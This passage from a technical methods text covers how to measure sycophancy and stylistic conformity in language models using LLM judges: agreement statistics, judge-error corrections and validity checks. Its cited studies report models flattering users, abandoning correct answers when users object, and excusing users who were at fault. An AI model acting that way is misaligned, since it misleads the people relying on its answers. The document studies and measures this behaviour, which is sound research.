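Some traits can't be judged from the reply alone. ELEPHANT's judge, for example, needs the user's message to decide whether the reply accepts its assumptions. But people usually describe a quarrel from their own side, and a persuasive account may cause the judge to miss a reply that accepts a doubtful assumption. For these traits, the human-labelled cases should include some messages that are persuasive but misleading.

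## Agreement between raters and correction for judge error

Suppose that two laboratories run the washing-machine test with different judge models. In one, the judge labels 15 percentage points more replies as chatty after the chatty source than after the question alone. In the other, the difference is 11 points. The gap could have three sources:

- The model happened to write different replies in each laboratory.
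- A judge may label the same reply differently on another attempt.
- The two judges may disagree about what counts as chatty, as two people might.

### Three sources of variation

If *k* raters each score the same *n* replies *r* times, the variance of the average score is roughly

*V*(replies)/*n* + *V*(raters)/*k* + *V*(runs)/(*nkr*).

Here *V*(replies) is the variance among the model's replies, *V*(raters) is the variance in strictness among raters, and *V*(runs) is the variance when one rater scores the same reply again. Collecting more replies shrinks the terms for replies and runs, but not the term for raters. If one harsh judge scores a thousand replies, the average score will be precise but will still reflect that judge's harshness.

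Published estimates seem to conflict on the largest source of variance in scores. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the model's sampling caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as the judging did. But the same panel of three judges scored everything, so the judging variance does not include differences between judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares three judges and has one judge repeat its scoring ten times. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 across one judge's runs and 0.100 to 0.221 across judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in strictness between judges made up over 94 percent of the variance in a benchmark score when one judge scored one response to each scenario.

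A judge's general strictness cancels out in a conformity test, but disagreement about particular replies may not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the two for safety ratings, attributing 43.8 percent of the variance to the choice of judge and another 16.7 percent to disagreement about particular replies. If judges disagree mostly about warm replies, for example, and a chatty source makes replies warmer, the size of the measured shift will depend on the judge.

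Agreement on scores is therefore weak evidence of agreement on shifts. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement for three judges scoring answers on a left-right scale. Their scores for the model's baseline leaning correlated at 0.91 or more, but their scores for the shift after users stated their identity and an opinion correlated at only 0.38 to 0.76.

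Some of that drop is to be expected. If scores vary equally in both conditions, the reliability of the difference between them is

(*ρ* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*),

where *ρ* is the reliability of the scores in each condition and *c* is the correlation between the two conditions. With *ρ* = 0.91 and an invented *c* of 0.80, the result is 0.55. Subtraction removes most of what the judges agreed on, such as which answers lean left in any case, and keeps the noise from both conditions. An experimenter who wants to know whether judges agree about conformity should calculate the shift separately for each judge and compare the shifts.

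### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading when a trait is rare, because two raters who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

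Suppose two people label 200 replies from a test in which the source had little effect, so few replies are chatty. The counts are invented.

| | Second rater: chatty | Second rater: not chatty |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: chatty | 4 | 8 |
| First rater: not chatty | 8 | 180 |

The raters agree on 184 replies, or 92 percent. Each calls 12 replies chatty, or 6 percent, so

*P*ₑ = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887

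and

κ = (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

One rater called 12 replies chatty, and the other agreed on only four of them. The 92 percent agreement comes almost entirely from replies that neither rater called chatty, which are the least informative in a test of conformity. If each rater had called half the replies chatty, the same 92 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Kappa depends on how common the trait is as well as on how good the raters are, so a low kappa doesn't always mean that the raters are poor. Suppose that two raters each correctly label 80 percent of chatty replies and 95 percent of the others, and that their errors are independent. If half the replies are chatty, the raters agree 79 percent of the time and kappa is 0.58. If only 5 percent are chatty, they agree 89 percent of the time and kappa is 0.33. The usual labels, "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and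 "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, don't account for this. The problem is especially relevant to conformity tests because the trait is often rarer in one condition than in the other, so kappa may differ between conditions even if the raters are equally good in both.

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa penalizes a one-point disagreement as much as a four-point one. This is a serious drawback when judges often differ by only one point. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, pairs of judges gave the same score to only 49 to 63 percent of answers but came within one point on 81 to 87 percent. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements as partial agreement.

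Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

and it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with a choice of how much each size of disagreement should count. For the table above it is also 0.29. An overall alpha can hide weak spots. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.91 among three judges of political stance when the prompts came from templates. On the war in Ukraine, it was 0.60. The judges may have found that topic harder, or the answers may have been so alike that little disagreement was expected by chance, which lowers alpha in the same way that a rare trait lowers kappa.

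For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = *V*(items) ÷ [*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error)].

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies it to repeated calls to a judge, treating each call as a separate rater. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variance in scores, and noise within a question for 44.7 percent. Averaging three calls would raise the between-question share to 0.553 ÷ (0.553 + 0.447/3), or 79 percent.

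An ordinary correlation cannot replace these coefficients, because it ignores any constant gap between raters. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45. In a conformity test that compares average scores, the constant gap would cancel, so kappa would understate how well this judge works for that test. If the experimenter instead counts replies above a cutoff, the gap matters because it changes which replies reach the cutoff.

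### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had chatbots advise people on 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money. Claude Sonnet 4 read all 10,019 conversations and marked which arguments from a prepared list the chatbot had raised. Research assistants did the same for 160 conversations, with two assistants labeling each one. The research assistants agreed with each other on 72.9 percent of the labels, and Claude agreed with them on 79.0 percent.

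It may seem odd that a judge could match people better than they match one another, but it follows if the people make more mistakes. Suppose that each label has a right answer, that people find it with probability *h* and the judge with probability *j*, and that their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

people with each other = *h*² + (1 − *h*)²

judge with people = *hj* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *j*).

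Conlon and Schwardmann point out that accuracies of about 0.84 for people and 0.93 for the judge would produce the observed agreement rates. At those accuracies, a person would agree with the judge more often than with another person, because the judge makes fewer mistakes.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it fits two unknown accuracies to only two agreement rates. If the judge and the assistants tend to miss the same subtle arguments, their errors are not independent, and the judge's accuracy is lower than 0.93.

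Raw agreement also overstates the reliability of both the assistants and the judge. The assistants marked an argument as present 31.2 percent of the time, so a rater who always answered "no" would have matched them on 68.8 percent of labels. Their kappa with each other is about 0.37. The judge's kappa with them was about 0.51, assuming that it answered "yes" about as often as they did, an assumption the published regression supports.

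Conlon and Schwardmann also collected ratings from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement with the user. For flattery, the judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.45, while people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.22. For agreement with the user, the judge's correlation with people was 0.30, lower than the 0.42 between people, though that difference could be due to chance.

For a study of conformity, it is more useful to compare how much the ratings rose when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic. People's ratings of flattery rose by 0.69 points and the judge's by 0.63, although the judge's started almost a point higher. People's ratings of agreement with the user rose by 1.16 points and the judge's by 0.68. The judge was therefore a good substitute for people in measuring the change in flattery. It may have missed part of the change in agreement, but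 the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Comparing a judge with the median of several people's scores can also favour the judge, because a median is steadier than any one person's score. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become sycophantic when the prompt contains stored memories about the user. On the 40 cases used in choosing a judge, the judge's weighted kappa with the median human score was 0.66, while people compared with one another averaged 0.56. Another person's kappa with the median would probably have been above 0.56 too.

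High agreement may also mean that the judge has simplified the task. Han and colleagues tested 54 judges on whether answers were factually correct. Human experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.80, and four judges were unusually consistent with the experts, the highest at 0.81. Han and colleagues say this could reflect either greater reliability or a tendency to oversimplify complex cases. Oversimplification is a bigger concern for style than for facts, because careful readers often differ about style.

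In a separate check, Pulipaka and colleagues compared the judge with one human annotator on 50 replies, counting a score of 3 or more out of 5 as sycophantic. They agreed on 78 percent of replies, with a kappa of 0.54. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Judge: sycophantic | Judge: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator: sycophantic | 25 | 6 |
| Annotator: acceptable | 5 | 14 |

The table is more useful than the kappa because it separates two kinds of error. The judge recognised 25 of the 31 sycophantic replies, a sensitivity of 81 percent, and labelled 14 of the 19 acceptable replies as acceptable, a specificity of 74 percent. With only 19 acceptable replies, the true specificity could easily be anywhere from about 55 to 90 percent.

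### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judged rate can be corrected using these two error rates. The method is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to judge models.

Let *θ* be the true share of replies with a trait. The judge labels a reply positive either because it has the trait and the judge recognises it, or because it lacks the trait and the judge makes a mistake. The judged rate is therefore

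judged rate = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with *θ* gives

judged rate = *θ* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for *θ* gives the correction:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator removes the false positives the judge would produce if no reply had the trait. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. Dividing by *J* scales up the result to correct for the judge's limited ability to distinguish replies with the trait from those without it.

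Suppose that a judge labels 40 percent of the exposed replies and 25 percent of the unexposed ones as chatty, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. Then *J* is 0.65, and the true rates are

exposed: (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.385

unexposed: (0.25 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.65 = 0.154.

The corrected difference is 23 points, compared with 15 from the judge's labels. When the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the false positives cancel and the corrected difference is the judged difference divided by *J*. An imperfect judge of this kind always understates conformity.

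That changes if the judge's errors depend on the condition. Suppose that the chatty source also makes the plain replies slightly warmer, so that the judge mistakes more of them for chatty, and specificity in the exposed condition falls to 0.75. The exposed rate becomes

(0.40 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.273,

and the difference shrinks to 12 points. If specificity in that condition fell below about 0.67, the corrected difference would be negative, and the source would have made the model less chatty.

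Lee and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if length, style or the type of prompt affects the judge's errors. This is a particular problem for studies of stylistic conformity, because the experimenter changes the prompt to change the style. They suggest estimating the error rates separately within groups, such as short and long replies, and then combining the corrected results.

The *PersistBench* figures show that correcting for judge error can change a rate greatly, but also that error rates measured on one set of replies may not hold for another. The judge labelled 36 percent of GPT-5.2's replies as sycophantic when each prompt was run once. With a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.74, the corrected rate is about 18 percent. For Grok 4, the judged rate was 99 percent, and the same correction gives an impossible 134 percent. A judge that detects 81 percent of sycophantic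 replies can't label 99 percent of replies sycophantic, so its sensitivity to Grok 4's replies must have been higher. It probably detects blatant sycophancy more easily than borderline cases, and the 50 replies in the check probably included more borderline ones.

In its main results, *PersistBench* also counts a model as failing a prompt if the judge labels any of three replies sycophantic, which raises the false positive rate. With a specificity of 0.74 and independent judge errors, a model that was never sycophantic would fail on 60 percent of prompts.

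### Errors in the human labels

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, but human raters also make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 16 percent of the replies in each category, as the research assistants may have done in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. A true difference of 23 percentage points between conditions would then shrink to (1 − 2 × 0.16) × 23, or about 16 points, in the human labels. Correcting the judge to match those labels would also give a difference of about 16 points.

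Having three people label each reply and taking the majority would help. If each is right 84 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right

0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 ≈ 0.93

of the time, and the 23 points would appear as about 20. This works only where the disagreement is error. If people mean different things by "chatty", the experimenter should correct toward each reading separately.

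### Calibration for each condition

Experimenters estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of human-labelled replies. Using one set for both conditions reduces the expense of labelling, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can lead to errors. In that study, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. A judge read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler could then check every estimate against the answer key.

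In biology, Gemma was right on 76.6 percent of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8 percent, a true difference of 4.8 points in Gemma's favour. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected difference was 12.7 points in Qwen's favour. The judge accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's sound explanations but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct both models' scores. The corrected difference was 33.0 points in Qwen's favour, with a 95 percent interval from 19.4 to 49.3. With a second judge, the difference was 21.8 points, again in the wrong direction, and the interval also excluded zero.

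The correction made the error worse because it divided an already wrong difference by Qwen's *J*, which was only 0.38. A conformity test compares exposed and unexposed replies instead of two models. If the judge's error rates differ between the two kinds of reply, an experimenter who calibrates on unexposed replies and applies the result to exposed ones makes the same mistake.

Fiedler derives the size of the bias. If the calibration comes from one condition and the experimenter applies it to the other, the corrected rate in the second is off by

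[*θ* × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − *θ*) × (change in specificity)] ÷ *J*,

where *θ* is the true rate in the second condition, each change is its value minus the calibrated one, and *J* comes from the calibration. In the chatty example, the true exposed rate was 0.273 and specificity fell by 0.10, so the bias is 0.727 × 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or 11 points. That is the gap between the 23 points that a shared calibration gives and the true 12.

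Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology, this check revealed a clear problem. Gemma's *J* was 0.09, close to random labelling, and the interval for the difference in *J* excluded zero. But a shared calibration can mislead even when the check finds no difference. In mathematics, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6).

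In a conformity test, the experimenter should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, not just *J*. Suppose that reading a chatty source makes the judge more likely to call any reply chatty, which raises its sensitivity by 0.10 and lowers its specificity by 0.10. The two changes cancel in *J*, but with a *J* of 0.65 the formula gives a bias of 15 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

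An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise. For each condition, people label a random sample of replies, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judged rate in the larger set − judged rate in the sample).

Suppose that people find 39 percent of the sampled replies chatty, and the judge labels 42 percent of the sample and 40 percent of the larger set as chatty. The sample seems to contain slightly too many chatty replies, so the estimate should be lower. With *λ* = 0.64, it is 0.39 + 0.64 × (0.40 − 0.42), or 37.7 percent. The original method sets *λ* to 1. A refinement called PPI++ uses the *λ* that minimizes the variance of the estimate. For a poor judge, this *λ* is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human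 labels. With the same judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a *J* close to zero, which makes its estimate very unstable.

The two methods also rest on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid even if the trait is more common in the replies under study than in the calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The original form of prediction-powered inference is biased if the trait's frequency differs. In a conformity test the frequency is expected to differ between conditions, so prediction-powered inference needs a separate human-labelled sample for each condition. Fiedler shows that the only unbiased version of PPI++ with a shared calibration sample is identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction.

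The example with 40 and 25 percent shows the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 replies in each condition, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 in both. The intervals are approximate.

| Method | Human labels | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | None | 15 points | 11 to 19 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on unexposed replies only | 200 | 23 points | 15 to 31 |
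| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated separately | 400 | 23 points | 10 to 36 |
| Human labels alone | 400 | 23 points | 15 to 31 |
| PPI++, separately for each condition | 400 | 23 points | 16 to 30 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain the true difference. If specificity in the exposed condition were 0.75, a shared calibration would still give a difference of 23 points, with an interval from 15 to 31, which excludes the true value of 12.

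With separate calibration, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than using the 400 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 before the corrected judge can beat the human labels used to calibrate it, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of replies. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. In this example, PPI++ does better than the human labels alone, but the gain is small for a judge of this quality.

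PPI++ does not fully correct for judge error either. In Fiedler's biology test, it was the only method that got the direction of the difference right, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8, just outside the interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Because the judge was so poor, the estimate depended mostly on the labelled questions, which probably happened to suit Gemma better than the rest did. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate.

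### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for evaluations that use a judge. Adapted to conformity, a report should state:

- how many replies the model wrote in each condition, how many raters labelled them, and how often each judge repeated its labels;
- the table of counts for people against people and for the judge against people, from which a reader can calculate raw agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity;
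- sensitivity and specificity in each condition, with intervals, and how the experimenter chose the replies that people labelled;
- the difference between conditions before and after correction, the method of correction, and whether the conditions shared a calibration set;
- which sources of variation the interval covers, since an interval based only on the number of replies leaves out errors in the calibration and differences between judges.

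If the same questions appear in both conditions, the interval should also account for the pairing. Fiedler does this by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. Fiedler keeps each question's two replies together and resamples the calibration set separately.

When *J* is low or the error rates differ between conditions, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of picking the method that gives the most favourable result. In the chatty example, an experimenter who had calibrated only on unexposed replies could report that the share of replies the judge labelled chatty was 15 points higher after the chatty source, but not that the model's chattiness rose by 23 points.

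## Whether the measures are valid

Correction can bring a judge model's labels into line with human labels, but it can't show that either set of labels measures style. Suppose an experimenter asks a judge to rate how chatty the replies about the washing machine are, but the judge gives one point for every 15 words. It gives the same reply the same score every time, and another judge that scores the same way agrees with it perfectly. The chatty source makes the replies longer, so the scores rise and the experimenter reports conformity, even though a source written like a long, stiff legal letter might raise the scores more.

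This judge is reliable, because repeated measurements agree, but it is not valid, because it doesn't measure what it is named after. A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), people and judge models rated replies for verbosity, defined as disclaimers, preambles and other unrequested additions. Across the 25 models, the judge models' average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words per reply, and people's at 0.44. The judge models were apparently rating length more than unrequested additions.

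The problem is common enough that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks for it and ends with a checklist. Psychologists have long divided validity into several kinds, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, apply to language models. For stylistic conformity, five checks are useful:

- coverage: the measure registers all the parts of style that the claim is about;
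- agreement: other ways of measuring the same thing give similar results;
- independence: the scores don't follow something else, such as topic or stance;
- prediction: the scores match how models behave in ordinary use;
- response to a planted difference: the scores rise when someone writes more of the style into a text.

### Coverage

Most measures cover only part of a style. If a model adopts a source's bullet points and nothing else, a count of function words may not change. The experimenter could then report no conformity in function words, but could not rule out conformity in other parts of the style.

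An experimenter can find such gaps by showing readers pairs of exposed and unexposed replies, asking them to list every difference in manner, and noting which differences none of the measures would detect. If readers keep mentioning warmth and no measure scores it, the experimenter can add a measure of warmth or narrow the claim. Ye and colleagues report that researchers rarely check the coverage of newly written tests for language models.

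A measure can also cover too much. Contreras's deference scale includes staying within the scope of a request and treating instructions as fixed, so it is broader than sycophancy. A reply that gives only the number the user asked for would count as deferential, even if its style is nothing like the user's.

### Questionnaires, people and judges

One easy way to measure a model's style would be to ask the model about it. Contreras tested whether such answers match behaviour. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered 300 questionnaire items 30 times, on tendencies such as giving more background than the user asked for. The answers formed five scales, all with an internal consistency of at least 0.93. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests. Three judge models rated all the replies except those from their own developers' models, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies.

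The questionnaire scores correlated with people's ratings of the models' replies at only 0.09 on average. For guardedness, meaning caution and a tendency to refuse, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly less guarded than average on the questionnaire, but people rated its replies almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Although the questionnaire was highly reliable, it was a poor guide to what the models wrote, so asking a model whether it adapts to a user's style can't replace measuring its replies.

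People and judges agreed better, with an average correlation of 0.51 across models. Their agreement on individual replies depended heavily on the trait. The figures below are intraclass correlations.

| Trait | Judges with people | People with one another | Judges with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .51 | .43 | .82 |
| Verbosity | .45 | .42 | .61 |
| Responsiveness (adapting to and engaging with the user) | .42 | .18 | .49 |
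| Boldness | .16 | .25 | .43 |
| Deference | .12 | .20 | .31 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for people are based on averaged ratings and those for judges on a single judge. Contreras also chose the 300 replies to include some that the judges scored low, medium and high, which tends to raise agreement between judges and people. The figures in the left-hand column would probably be lower for an ordinary set of replies.

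Noise in the human ratings explains part of the low figure for deference. To estimate how well the judges would match noise-free ratings, one can divide their ordinary correlation with people by the square root of the human ratings' reliability:

deference: 0.14 ÷ √0.20 ≈ 0.31

guardedness: 0.60 ÷ √0.43 ≈ 0.92.

These estimates are rough because the human reliabilities are uncertain. But the gap between 0.31 and 0.92 is large, and most of it probably reflects a real difference in how well the judges recognise the two traits. For responsiveness, the judges agreed with people as closely as a perfect judge could, given the noise in the human ratings.

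Subtle conformity is probably more like deference than guardedness. A refusal is easy to recognise, but people may disagree about whether a reply has become slightly more accommodating. If a source raised each trait by half a standard deviation, and the judge responded to this change as it does to ordinary differences between replies, its scores would rise by about 0.46 standard deviations for guardedness and 0.16 for deference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of *d* standard deviations, an experimenter needs about 16/*d*² replies in each condition, which is about 75 for guardedness and more than 600 for deference. If a judge finds no change in deference over a hundred replies, that is therefore very weak evidence that deference stayed the same.

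Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence if they share a fault. On responsiveness, the questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. Comparing only the questionnaire and the judge models would have made both look valid. The difference between the two correlations may be due to chance, since it was only just significant in one of several possible tests. Or the questionnaire answers and the judge models' ratings may both reflect an idea of the helpful assistant that models learned in training and that people don't fully share. For conformity, agreement between a word count and blinded human comparisons, which have different weaknesses, would be more convincing than agreement between two judge models.

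### Independence from content

Topic can leak into style embeddings, and a measure with this fault may look better in an ordinary test than one without it. In *Style or Content?*, programs were trained to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. One program, trained on different passages from each translation, mostly learned content. It was right 94.9 percent of the time in the ordinary test, which preserved the link between passage and translation, but only 55.3 percent of the time when both translations covered the same passages. Guessing would give 50 percent. Another program, trained on the same passages in both translations, scored between 86 and 89 percent in every test.

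A conformity test measures shifts in style, so the experimenter should check whether the shifts, as well as the scores, are independent of length and content. This means calculating, for each question, how much the style score, length, similarity of content and rate of each recommendation changed between conditions. If the shift in the "chattiness" score follows the shift in length more closely than it follows people's ratings of chattiness, the score is probably measuring length.

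### An instruction in a different place

Prompt details unrelated to the source can also change the result. In SycEval's free-text test, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and then the user objects. The objection ends with a request for just the correct answer in a concise response. To examine this detail, Gupta and colleagues moved the request, word for word, into the original question.

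Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 54.7 percent of its correct answers when the request was in the objection and 42.8 percent when it was in the question. For Qwen3 4B, moving the request had no detectable effect on the overall rate of giving in, which covers both initially correct and initially wrong answers. That rate changed by 0.7 points, and a statistical test ruled out a change as large as 4.5 points. Qwen's rate of abandoning correct answers did fall, from 32.8 to 28.8 percent, so the evidence for no effect applies only to the overall rate.

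The drop in Llama's rate also depended on the objection. When the user named an answer as well as objecting, moving the request raised the rate slightly, from 79.5 to 81.8 percent. These are small models tested on a single benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. But they show that an incidental choice can affect a comparison, since the gap between the two models was 21.9 points with the request in one place and 14.0 with it in the other.

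The judge was reliable. It agreed with the majority of four annotators at a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.63 between the annotators themselves. Llama's behaviour did change, but the 54.7 percent figure does not measure its general tendency to give in, because the figure also depends on where the user asked for a short answer.

This problem would affect a test of style even more. Moving the request lengthened Llama's replies from 175 to 509 characters and Qwen's from 276 to 797. If a formatting instruction were next to the source in one condition and next to the question in the other, the replies could differ greatly in length even if the source had no influence. Formatting instructions should therefore be in the same place in every condition. Repeating the test with them elsewhere would show whether the measured conformity depends on their position.

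### Behaviour in use

Most tests start a new conversation for each question, but people often use chatbots that have access to earlier messages or stored notes about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent 90 messages each on average. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from Reddit posts, and the community had blamed the poster in each. A judge counted a reply as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the user's part.

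For three of the models, the table shows the rate without history and how many percentage points each kind of context added. The unrelated conversations were synthetic and contained nothing about the user. The memory profile was a summary of the student's own conversations.

| Model | No history | Student's conversations | Unrelated conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +5 | +16 |
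| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +9 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | +15 | No significant change |

A memory profile also added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT 5.1, neither the students' conversations nor the memory profiles made a significant difference. A test without history can therefore understate sycophancy considerably, but the amount depends on the model and on how a product stores and presents information about the user.

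For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated conversations increased agreeableness about as much as real ones, so some of the increase was not conformity to the user. A long prompt alone may make some models more agreeable. The unrelated conversations serve as a control, like asking a model to reconsider without showing it anything new. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for part of their effect.

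Jain and colleagues studied another form of sycophancy by having the students rate how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched the students' own views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference for either model. The match improved only where the model could infer the student's politics accurately. A model's tendency to excuse the user is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether it will adopt the user's political perspective. The evidence is limited because the two forms of sycophancy involved different tasks, and two models are too few for a useful correlation between the forms.

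The study did not test whether models mirror a user's style or tone, so it is unknown whether history increases stylistic conformity too. An experimenter could rank models by their shifts in a short test like the washing-machine example, then rank them again by how much they adapt in long conversations with real users. This would need many models, because a correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of scores would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89 with ten models, compared with 0.27 to 0.80 with 25.

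### A planted difference

Nobody knows the true amount of conformity in a real reply, so the comparisons above can only test one imperfect measure against another. Experimenters can avoid this problem by editing texts themselves, because they then know what changed.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, used small edits to test seven judge models. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the format, word order or register of a claim, and a good judge should ignore these. Others made the claim broader or more certain, and a good judge should notice. Chen and colleagues measured

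invariance = *P*(same verdict | the edit should not matter)

sensitivity = *P*(different verdict | the edit should matter).

Averaged over the judges, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity 0.319. The judges were consistent largely because they seldom changed their verdicts at all. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Testing only whether a judge ignores irrelevant changes would not reveal this problem. Averaging the two scores could also hide it, because a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does would both average 0.5.

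The judges most often missed small changes in how firmly a claim was worded. Removing a hedge changed the verdict 21 percent of the time and adding an intensifier 23.5 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for extending the claim to a new domain. Hedges and intensifiers are also a large part of tone, so this is a reason to test judges of style in the same way. It isn't direct evidence that judges of style would miss these changes, because the judges here were looking for exaggerated claims. Chen and colleagues also used a cutoff to turn each judge's graded score into a verdict, so a score could change without changing the verdict. An experimenter measuring small shifts in style should use the graded scores.

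Which edits to a text should change a judge's verdict depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Rewording a formal claim informally should change a judgment of its tone, but not of whether it is exaggerated.

### A validation experiment for style

The same idea can test every measure of stylistic conformity at once. For the chatty style in the washing-machine example, the steps could be:

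1. Write 40 plain replies. Half are about a washing machine and half about a bicycle, and in each half, ten recommend repair and ten recommend replacement.
2. List eight features of the chatty source, such as contractions, exclamation marks and opening with "Oh".
3. Write five versions of each reply, with zero, two, four, six and eight of these features. Choose the features at random for each reply, and keep the advice and the number of words the same.
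4. Have three people who don't know the purpose compare the versions, and drop any whose meaning has changed.
5. Score all the remaining versions with each measure, in random order.

The human check matters because edits that seem harmless can change the content. Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen claims with filler such as "as is well known", which adds an assertion as well as words. For 67.4 percent of one batch of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much was being claimed. Filtering out a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9 percent.

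The results might look like this, with invented scores from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the average change in score when only the topic or only the recommendation differs.

| Measure | 0 features | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Topic | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of chattiness | 18 | 30 | 43 | 57 | 69 | 2 | 1 |
| Style embedding | 40 | 42 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 9 | 1 |
| Judge that really scores length | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

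The chattiness judge does well because its score rises steadily with the amount of style and hardly responds to anything else. The embedding score also rises with style, but a change of topic moves it as much as six chatty features would, so it is usable only if the topics match. The length judge's score is unaffected by topic and recommendation, but also by style.

To show that topic has no meaningful effect on a measure, the experimenter should decide beforehand how large an effect would be tolerable, such as half the effect of adding one feature, and then test whether the effect of topic is smaller than that. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of test for Qwen. A non-significant effect of topic is not enough, because the experiment may be too small to detect one.

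The planted versions also make later results easier to interpret. If a model's replies average 30 on the judge's scale without the source and 43 with it, the shift is about as large as adding two chatty features. If a measure can't distinguish two features from none with the planned number of replies, a finding of no conformity rules out only larger changes.

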